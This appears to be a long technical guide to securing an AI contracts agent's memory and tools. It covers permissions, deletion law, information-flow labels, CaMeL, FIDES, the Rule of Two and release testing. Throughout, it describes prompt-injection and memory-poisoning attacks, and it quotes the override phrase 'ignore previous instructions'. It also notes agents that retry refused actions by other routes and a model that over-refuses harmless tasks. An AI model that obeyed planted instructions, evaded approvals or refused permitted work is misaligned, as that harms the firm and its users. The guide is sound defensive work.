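*GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories in 91 long scenarios set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. Its overall score multiplies three rates: how often a system answers usefully, keeps protected information from the wrong people, and keeps deleted information forgotten. A system that scored 90%, 80% and 80% would get 58% overall. No method did well on all three. Giving the model the whole history with every question often scored best but used many more tokens. Memory systems that used fewer tokens still disclosed forbidden or deleted details.

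Some of GateMem's questions are designed to extract a protected fact through indirect inference or a false pretext. An attacker can also use each answer to choose the next question, as in ADAM, an attack listed by Lin and colleagues that systematically extracts an agent's stored data. Instructing the model to keep secrets is a weak defence, because the attacker can keep rephrasing the question. *AIM* (2026) instead applies the restriction in the memory's search index, so that one user's private entries never appear in another user's results. Repeated questioning can then extract only what the attacker's own account is allowed to see.

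The contracts agent should keep a separate memory for each user by default. A shared memory could hold procedures that a named employee has approved. If the firm also stores facts in the shared memory, only people who can open every document used to make an entry should be able to read it. For example, if 25 users can open one contract and 13 can open another, at most 13 should be able to read a summary of both.

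### Memory that outlives permission

A saved summary copies part of a document, but the document's access-control list doesn't cover the copy. Suppose the contracts manager joins a team in March to evaluate bids for a new haulage contract, and the agent reads five restricted bids for her. It saves the note "Lowest bid £1.9 million; the firm will pay up to £2.1 million". In June she moves to another department and an administrator removes her access. By the next day, the search index no longer returns the bids to her. In July she asks what haulage costs, and the agent gives her both figures from its saved note.

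The note would also survive if the owner deleted the bids or changed their label to "Highly confidential". It may have descendants too, such as a session summary that repeats the figures or a saved procedure to open haulage negotiations at £1.8 million. The firm could respond in three ways:

| Remedy | If the manager loses access | If the owner deletes the bids | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a pointer to the passage | The document store refuses to open it | The pointer leads nowhere | A lookup at each recall, and no memory of what isn't in a document |
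| Save the text but recheck rights at recall | Software withholds the note | Software withholds the note, but the text stays in storage | A permission check for every source |
| Delete everything derived from the source | The note disappears, even for colleagues who still have access to a shared memory | The note disappears if software finds every copy | A complete record of what came from what |

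The simplest remedy is to store a pointer to the document instead of its contents, because the document store's own access rules then apply each time the agent opens it. The pointer's description must not reveal anything sensitive either. "Maximum price for haulage bids", for example, reveals that the firm has set one. Pointers also can't preserve a conclusion that the agent drew from several documents.

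Rechecking handles such conclusions, but the software has to check every source. Recalling ten entries with five sources each takes 50 permission checks. If permission is denied for one source, the software has to withhold the whole entry, even if the useful part came from the other four. It should also check the current sensitivity label, and withhold the entry if a check fails or a source has disappeared.

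Marking an entry as withdrawn does nothing unless the software enforces the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement. In one example, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one forbade it. Two systems returned both versions and ranked the withdrawn policy first in every scenario, and the agent took the unsafe action in more than two out of five trials. The experiment tested only outdated policies, but a permission flag would fail in the same way if the software didn't check it at recall. Shen and colleagues built a guard that intercepts each read and withholds withdrawn entries, but it works only if the memory system reveals their status or the returned entries visibly conflict.

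Agents often fail to delete a fact when a user asks them to. Goel and colleagues tested five memory systems by having users ask an agent to forget particular facts. The best system complied with 47% of requests, another with 19%, and the other three with none. No system complied with more than 4% of requests to correct a fact. Some of these failures came from how the test connected to the products. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its identifier, but the test didn't use that function. An administrator with direct controls should therefore do better than a user who asks in the chat. But even the best system in the test only hid the entry from search and kept the text in a log.

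Other systems let unused memories fade by giving them less weight. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that the right query can still retrieve a faded entry, and that deleting an entry by hand leaves behind the summaries and vectors made from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more thorough method: find everything derived from the source, disable it, remove cached copies, and rebuild the rest from material the agent may still use. In the haulage case, this method would remove the £1.8 million procedure as well as the original note.

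For the contracts agent, pointers suit anything already in a document, and rechecking suits conclusions drawn from several documents. When a source must be deleted, the firm should also delete the entries derived from it. An expiry date limits the damage when the provenance is incomplete. A 90-day expiry would have removed the note on the bids by July, but the summary and the procedure would need their own expiry dates.

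### Erasure and the duty to keep records

Data-protection law is another reason to delete. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose for processing it requires. Possible future use is a weak purpose for keeping an agent's notes about people. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it, and Article 12 normally gives the organisation a month to respond to a request. Hiding an entry from the agent's search doesn't erase it, because the organisation still holds the data.

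Other laws require the firm to keep records. Tax and company law commonly set minimum periods for keeping accounts, and a firm that expects a lawsuit may have to stop deleting anything relevant, which is known as a litigation hold. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and can't replace it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge may have the jury presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party. An agent that automatically deletes its notes after 90 days could destroy information the firm had to preserve and expose it to action under this rule.

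The GDPR has exceptions that cover part of this conflict. The right to erasure doesn't apply where the organisation needs the data for legal claims or to meet an obligation under EU or member-state law. An American preservation duty is not itself such an obligation, so the firm would have to rely on another ground, such as the exception for legal claims. Each exception covers only the data needed for its purpose.

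Suppose the haulage supplier's former account manager asks the firm to erase her data while the firm is in a dispute with the supplier. The agent's memory records that she agreed by phone to waive a fee, and that she prefers calls after the school run. The firm can probably keep the note about the fee until the dispute ends, but it doesn't have that reason to keep the note about when to call her. It should move the first note to a separate archive that lawyers can open but the agent can't search. Deleting the second note, and pausing scheduled deletion only for entries relevant to the dispute, would meet the firm's duties to erase personal data and preserve evidence better than freezing the whole memory.

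The rules on storage and deletion also need to cover the log. Microsoft recommends logging every time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, but warns that the firm has to balance this against privacy. If the log copies the full text of each entry, it will still contain notes the firm has deleted from the agent's memory. For personal details, it's safer to log only the entry's identifier, source, time and the action, and to keep any text that an investigation might need in a restricted store with its own deletion date.

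## Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive data and outgoing channels

Even with careful rules on memory, the contracts agent reads suppliers' emails, opens restricted contracts and sends mail, often in the same session. The firm can choose a model that is better at refusing hostile instructions, or design the software so that the model can do little harm if it obeys them.

### How far filters and training go

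David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can always find another wording. More sophisticated defences have also failed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks beat one combination of training methods in every attempt and got past 12 other defences about as easily.

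David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the agent can do. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also passes on a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an agent processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do.

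Recent models resist most attacks, which strengthens the case for relying on better-trained models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models, each run on 949 attack cases without any extra defence. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's instruction in 36.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger, so an outsider writing to a company would usually succeed less often.

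Still, as with filters, repeated attempts make a successful attack more likely. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and the competition's successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a model can resist attackers who adapt. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, the model that scored zero. Caution can also make a model less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. A well-trained model is worth choosing because fewer attacks will reach the other safeguards, but the firm should still plan for the model to fail.

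### Labels and a fixed rule

Information-flow control, a method from computer security, tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents by labelling each piece of data. The label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it, and lists the people who may read it.

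When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and, as with entries in a shared memory, its permitted readers are those who may read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its input, since nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a fixed rule. Kolluri and colleagues allow an agent to send data if it meets at least one of two conditions:

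- The decision to send rests only on trusted data.
- Every recipient may already read the data.

Suppose an outsider posing as a consultant emails the shared inbox and asks for a summary of the haulage agreement, which 25 of the agent's 40 users may open. The firm has told the agent to answer enquiries. The labels change as the agent works:

| Step | Trust label of the session | Who may read its contents |
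|---|---|---|
| The agent starts with the firm's instructions | Trusted | Anyone |
| It reads the email | Untrusted | The outsider and the 40 users |
| It opens the agreement and writes a summary | Untrusted | The 25 users |
| It tries to send the summary to the outsider | Untrusted | The 25 users, so the software blocks the email |

The email fails both conditions, because untrusted text influenced the decision and the outsider is not one of the 25 readers. The rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the email's wording, so it works even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. If one of the 25 readers had asked for the summary, the second condition would have let the agent send it to her.

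The first condition allows legitimate disclosures. If the contracts manager asks the agent to email a supplier a summary of that supplier's agreement, the software treats her request as trusted and lets the email go out, even though the supplier is not on the list of readers. But if the agent has already read a supplier's email in that session, the software treats the session as untrusted and blocks her request. This would happen constantly with an agent that handles mail all day.

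### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what the agent does. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" design, which uses one model to plan and another to read the untrusted text.

The planner receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the haulage renewal, a simplified version might be:

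```
agreement = open_contract("haulage supplier")
renews = reader("Does it renew automatically?", agreement)
if renews == "yes":
    send_email(to=registered_contact, text=request_for_new_terms)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When it reaches the second line, it passes the agreement to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter stores that answer with tags that record its sources and permitted readers. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the security policies are small Python functions that the interpreter runs when the program calls a tool.

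Suppose the agreement contains a hidden instruction to forward every contract to an outside address. The reading model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending email. The planner has already written the program and never receives the hidden text, so the text can't add a step. At worst, the instruction causes a wrong answer to the question about renewal.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. They divided each task's tools among several agents and protected each agent separately with CaMeL. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about 9 successes in 4,745 attempts. They ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so the drop comes from separating planning from reading.

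CaMeL also lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the program before seeing any data. If the haulage agreement refers to a side letter, the program can't open the letter unless the planner included a step for it. The program may also continue with the wrong material, for example if a search for the 2026 agreement returns the 2025 one. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the planner can't look at a result and adjust the program.

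CaMeL's interpreter has a known weakness in how it tracks the influence of untrusted text. If such text determines which branch of a program runs, a value set in that branch can still be labelled trusted. A planted sentence could therefore affect a value that later passes a check.

### FIDES and its successors

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the planner more freedom. It replaces untrusted results with names such as "email 1", which the planner can pass to other tools without seeing the text. The planner can also read the text, but the session then becomes untrusted. Alternatively, the planner can have a model without tools answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The firm's policy can let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer, because an answer that short can hardly carry hostile instructions.

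On AgentDojo, an undefended agent using GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks, and FIDES with its rules switched on fell for none. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | No defence | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

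Hiding the text recovered much of the loss in three of the four settings. The exception was travel, where the rules had blocked few legitimate actions and GPT-4o struggled to use the hidden values. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so the loss should be smaller with current models.

The perfect security score is partly due to the test's design. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm won't have a list of the fields attackers will use, so it will label some hostile text as trusted.

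Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES in 2026, gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. Without human approvals, it completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks using the model o3-mini, compared with 50% for FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. However, any hostile instruction in an endorsed email then counts as trusted, so the user needs to see the whole text.

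The most recent Microsoft system is Flowsh (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, *Flowsh*, 2026), a prototype designed for agents that run commands on a computer. Because the effects of a command are hard to predict, Flowsh runs it in isolation and records which files and websites it uses. It checks the labels before applying changes to files, and checks each web request before sending it. In tests without human approval, none of 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model after the injection.

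### What these designs let through

An attacker can still make the reading model return something false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model write an empty summary. If a supplier's letter gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90, CaMeL and FIDES can deliver that figure to the contracts manager without breaking their rules, because answering the user is not a restricted action. Labels could at least let the software show that the figure came from outside the organisation.

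The designs are also a poor fit for tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text, such as "do what the supplier asks in this email". In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks depend on what the agent finds, compared with about 43% of those in banking and Slack. The contracts agent will have few such tasks if it looks up notice periods, but many if it handles whatever arrives in the shared inbox.

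The agent's choices can leak information. Suppose the manager tells the agent to reply to a supplier only if its contract is up for renewal. The reply may contain nothing confidential, but the supplier learns something from receiving it. FIDES restricts the data in a message, but it doesn't restrict what an observer can infer from the agent's decision to send it. Preventing such inferences would mean blocking almost every outside action after the agent has read anything confidential.

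The designs also rely on the user and the tools being trustworthy, and they don't correct a model's ordinary mistakes. A planner that misinterprets the manager's request could send the wrong contract to a supplier, and the rule would allow it as a trusted decision.

### The Rule of Two

A firm that buys its agent may not be able to rebuild it around labels, but it can usually change which tools the agent has. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's lethal trifecta into a limit for each session. An agent should do no more than two of these things: process untrusted text, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If it needs to do all three, it should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The third item is broader than Willison's outgoing channel because it includes changes such as deleting a file.

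The contracts agent has all three, so the firm would have to give one up:

| Property removed | How the agent would work | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads the firm's own records and mail from verified colleagues | Help with suppliers' emails |
| Private data | It handles the inbox without access to contracts | Replies that take the contract into account |
| Changes and outside communication | It prepares drafts for a person to send | Replies sent overnight |

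Preparing drafts is the best choice for this agent, because it keeps most of its value to users. Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. The agent could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. As with the trifecta, the firm should treat sessions that share a memory as one session.

The rule limits the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but Meta warns that it doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's answers, excessive permissions or the agent's own mistakes.

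### Separate agents for reading and sending

The firm could also use one agent that reads outside mail but can't send messages, and another that sends messages but never opens outside mail. But the first agent has to pass information to the second, and that information can include hostile text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications on Slack. A hidden instruction in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in their main test worked this way.

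The solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents in separate fields, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. No attack succeeded after this change, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average. A firm with two simpler agents can get some of the same protection by letting the reading agent pass on only a supplier number, a date and a choice from a fixed list of requests. The sending agent could then handle routine replies but not unusual ones.

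### Restricting the outgoing channels

An allow-list names the places an agent may send data, and software blocks everything else. For email, the contracts agent could write only to addresses in the firm's supplier register. This would stop the false consultant, but a dishonest supplier is on the register and could still ask for a competitor's prices. The software should also check that each recipient belongs to the supplier whose documents the agent has opened in that session. Someone would have to register every new contact before the agent could write to them.

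Web access is harder to restrict, because even reading a page sends out its address, and the address can contain stolen text. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that were only permitted to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki. They argue that a fixed list of websites is either insecure or too strict, since a request to the same site may be harmless or harmful depending on what its address contains. Meta suggests letting an agent open only addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones it composed itself.

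The firm can also stop the agent's answers from loading outside images. That would have blocked one of the three ReLeak attacks and kept EchoLeak from sending out data without a click. To stop the other two ReLeak attacks, the firm would also have to cut off network access for the agent's code and for the software that processes its files. Users lose little without outside images, although some charts and logos will be missing. A link can still send data out if someone clicks it, so the firm should remove outside links from answers or display their full addresses.

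### Human approval and approval fatigue

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing anything risky. Kim and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. The loss of attention is more worrying. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

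*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a short command that ran a hidden script. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval prevents harm.

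Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not show what makes it dangerous. For example, "Send summary to j.smith@example.com?" doesn't reveal that the request came from an outsider or that the summary quotes a restricted contract. As with requests to save a memory, ordinary software should write the approval prompt. The prompt should show the exact text, the recipient, the documents used and whether outside text influenced the decision.

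Asking for approval less often should also help people pay attention to each request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude Code asked 84% fewer questions when it could act freely inside a restricted environment. That works only if someone has set the restrictions correctly. In Kim and colleagues' office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than an ordinary restricted environment that asked about everything it couldn't guarantee to be safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. If the contracts agent's 40 users each received five requests a day, the same reduction in approvals would cut the daily total from 200 to about 34.

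Human approval suits infrequent actions with serious consequences, such as sending a contract outside the firm. At night, when nobody is available to approve, the agent should leave drafts for the morning. After someone refuses a request, agents often try another way to get the same result, so the software has to block that result however the agent attempts it.

### Keeping labels in persistent memory

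A label protects later sessions only if the agent saves it with the memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an email assistant. The attacker's email planted an instruction that stayed inactive until the user mentioned a subject such as tax or health, then made the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked in 80% to 100% of tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory system.

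Das and colleagues then labelled every entry that the assistant saved after reading outside text. If the assistant recalled one of these entries in a new session, the software treated that session as untrusted and blocked all outgoing mail. The attack never succeeded, but the assistant could no longer complete tasks that required it to read mail and then send a reply. With a memory that searches past conversations, average completion across seven kinds of task fell from 99% to 71%. Average completion was also 71% when the assistant saved nothing from sessions in which it had read outside text, but 5% of attacks succeeded. That simpler rule is a reasonable choice for the contracts agent if the product can't store labels.

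Labels can disappear when a model rewrites what it has read. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that labels are lost once a value enters the model's conversation. A summary that the agent saves can then be mistaken for the agent's own work. Das and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case.

The safest solution is to give every note saved from a session the strictest label of anything in that session. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes this as sound but impractical, because one supplier's email would make every note from the session untrusted. It instead labels each note according to the passages that support it, accepting that an attacker may be able to disguise where a claim came from.

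*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) instead records the ancestry of each entry. It scores each link between an entry and its source by how strongly the source influenced the entry, and an entry inherits the untrusted label if all the links back to an outside source score above a threshold. Repeated rewriting can remove the label. If the first link scores 0.9 and each later one scores 30% less than the one before, the fifth scores 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the entry it leads to would not be labelled. A lower threshold keeps the label for longer but marks more harmless notes as untrusted. Most of the paper's tests used a fixed simulation instead of a live model, so the method's reliability in a working agent is uncertain.

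Some untrusted notes are correct and useful, so users need a way to approve them. In *PerMIT* (2026), the software shows the user the note's exact text. If the user confirms it, the software saves a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

Even if the label survives, it won't prevent every fraud. Suppose the agent recalls the fraudster's account number three weeks later, still marked as untrusted, and prepares to email it to the finance department. Finance staff are allowed to read supplier bank details, so the email meets the second condition for sending data and goes out. To stop it, the firm needs a stricter rule for payments that lets the agent pass on an account number only if the number itself is labelled as trusted.

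## Testing the agent before release

The firm may have set up the contracts agent's permissions, labels or outgoing channels wrongly, and only a test will reveal the mistake. A permission filter is ordinary software, so if even one forbidden document appears in a search result, there is a fault to fix before release. But a model's response to a hostile email varies from run to run, so a test can only estimate how often it goes wrong. The tester should use test accounts and invented data, with the same model version, connectors and settings that the firm will release.

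### The acceptance procedure

Permission tests come first because a leak in the search changes what every later attack could steal.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents that the user must not see | Any part of one reaches the model's input | The record of retrieved passages, then answers, titles and citations |
| Hostile text in each source | The attacker's action takes effect, or the agent repeats a planted falsehood without showing the conflict | Sent mail, changed records, and the log of a server the tester controls |
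| Attacks over several sessions | The agent saves hostile content as trusted, or acts on it later | The memory store after each session, and later actions |
| Requests after someone removes access | The agent still reveals the content after the delay the firm has agreed to accept | Answers at timed intervals, and the record of where each passage came from |
| Ordinary work | The completion rate falls by more than a limit set in advance, or a critical task fails | Comparison with known correct answers |

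For the permission test, each planted document contains an invented marker, such as "Larch-4471", that appears nowhere else. The tester might put one in a contract that only the legal team can open, then sign in as a junior buyer and ask a question that closely matches the contract. The tester should also ask the same question from a lawyer's account and check that the search finds the marker, because a broken search that finds nothing for anyone would otherwise look like a working filter. The tester also has to read the retrieved passages, because the model may receive a forbidden passage and leave it out of its answer.

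The list of who can write to each source shows where testers should put hostile text: email bodies, attachments, calendar invitations and shared files. It should also include tool descriptions, the text describing each tool to the model, if an outside supplier writes them. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by putting identical hostile text in either a tool's results or its description. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the text 8.8% of the time when it was in the results and 74.6% when it was in the description, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was placed, so a firm that tested only one location could pick the weaker model. For most models, though, testing only the results missed little, with a median underestimate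 of 1.4 percentage points.

Testers should vary the wording of the attacks. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 never obeyed plain commands to override its instructions, but averaged across all attack types, 10.7% of attacks against it succeeded. Testers should also vary the user's request, because an outside attacker can't know what the agent will be doing when it reads the malicious email.

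A safe test attack might tell the agent to send a marker to an address the tester owns. The tester should first request the same action as an ordinary user, because the attack can't succeed if the agent is unable to perform the action. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo has a similar control. If the model tries to send the marker and other software blocks it, the tester should record that separately, as a warning that only one safeguard held. The agent's own answer is poor evidence of whether an attack worked. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack counted only if the visible reply gave no sign of it, and contestants still succeeded 8,648 times.

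To test the removal of access, a user first asks about a restricted contract that contains a marker, so that the agent has a chance to save something from it. An administrator then removes her access, and she asks again after five minutes, an hour and a day. The tester repeats this after deleting a document and after changing its label. If the index synchronises nightly, the marker may legitimately appear for up to 24 hours. If it appears later, the record of retrieved passages should show whether it came from the index or the agent's memory.

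To test ordinary work, the firm could run 200 past requests with known answers, once with the safeguards on and once with them off. If the agent completes 90%, the uncertainty is about 4 percentage points either way, so a drop of 2 points could be due to chance. Some tasks should require the agent to follow an outsider's legitimate instructions, as in AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test whether its safeguard blocks useful work. The tester should also repeat some tasks with hostile text present. If the agent abandons its work whenever it finds a suspicious sentence, it leaks nothing, but anyone who can email it can stop it working.

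### Why single-session tests miss memory attacks

A typical prompt-injection benchmark gives the agent one task, then checks whether the attacker's action happened. For example, an agent might be asked to summarise an email in which a fraudster gives false bank account details. If the agent saves those details to memory and writes the summary correctly, it passes, because no money has moved. But it might use them to make a payment three weeks later, in a session the benchmark doesn't run.

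In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 644 cases of longer attacks because earlier benchmarks mostly used single exchanges or fixed scenarios. They found that defences designed for single exchanges did not reliably stop the longer attacks. In one example, an email, a code comment and a product description each contain a small false statement about the user, such as that she likes to automate uploads, but none contains a harmful request. When the agent later has to post the lines of a file, it recalls these statements together and publishes a social security number without checking.

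For the contracts agent, the tester could plant the false bank account in one session and then inspect the memory store. The tester then deletes the email, so that any later effect must come through memory, gives the agent some unrelated work, and finally asks where to send the haulage fee. The tester should repeat this sequence for each way the agent saves things: on command, under its standing policy, in summaries and as procedures. The tester should also run it once with an empty memory and once with a full one, since MemoryDojo found large differences between them. If several users share the memory, a different user should make the final request.

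### What an AgentDojo score means

Many of the published figures on prompt injection come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals. The tasks and goals are divided among four settings, and each setting pairs every task with every goal. The simulated office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 of the benchmark's 629 cases. Later versions have more than 900 cases.

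In each of Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, the agent works on a user's task with simulated tools, and the hostile text is in a place where an outsider could write, such as an email body. Ordinary code then checks what changed, for example whether the agent sent a particular email. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

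The benchmark produces three scores: the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. These scores need to be read together, because an agent that refuses every task would score zero for successful attacks but would also complete no tasks.

AgentDojo is good for comparing two designs under the same conditions, such as an agent with and without CaMeL, but it can't measure the contracts agent's failure rate. Its simulated user has a small, invented set of files, so the score doesn't show whether a search returns only files allowed by the firm's access-control lists. Each test case also ends when its task does, so the benchmark doesn't test persistent memory.

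An average success rate across an attacker's goals can hide the results for the important ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks on a 2024 model succeeded 57% of the time on average over five goals. These ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and attacks succeeded much more often on some than on others. CAISI also had to fix bugs in the standard scenarios and add cases for running malicious programs, stealing data in bulk and sending fraudulent emails. A firm that uses AgentDojo's method should likewise write goals for its own agent, such as disclosing a competitor's prices or changing a supplier's bank details.

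### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tester sends the contracts agent 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. Higher rates would produce a clean result even less often, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For n clean trials, the limit comes from

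(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An attacker who makes k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which for a 1% rate and 100 tries is about 63%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
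|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The firm would need about 5,800 clean trials to keep the chance in the last column to 5%. Software running overnight could complete that many, but a person writing emails by hand could not.

The calculation requires independent trials, and a tester can easily break that condition by reusing emails. Ten emails sent 30 times each make 300 trials but test only ten wordings. If none of the ten works, the upper limit on the chance that a new wording works is 26%, rather than 1%.

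An attacker's repeated tries are not independent. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With independent tries at 57% each, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after six, so some attacks must fail almost every time while others succeed within a few tries. Repeating the same email may therefore help an attacker less than independence would suggest. But real attackers change the email after a failure, which can raise the success rate of each try.

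### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their programs proposed a hostile text, observed the result, and used it to write the next one. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add markers or reminders to the prompt had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

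Contestants in a competition with more than 500 participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues gave their programs ample computing power and, when attacking filters, a confidence score that a real outsider might not see. All 12 defences relied on a model or a filter to resist or recognise the attack, so the results are weaker evidence against designs that restrict the agent's actions with fixed rules. A tester still has to check that the firm has applied those rules correctly.

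Newer models resist prompt injection far better, but a strong enough attacker still succeeds. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents shared notes and made up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. They tried to get the target model to make a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the target had resisted every attempt in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one each.

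Attacking agents controlled by Argon broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts each, and 34 within 320. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second number would have been about 26. One would expect attackers that learn to exceed that number, though chance may explain part of the gap. The attacker's ability mattered even more. With the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash in control, the agents broke none of the 100 scenarios in 150 attempts each. Judging only by those 15,000 failures, a tester using the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.02%, although Argon broke 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts.

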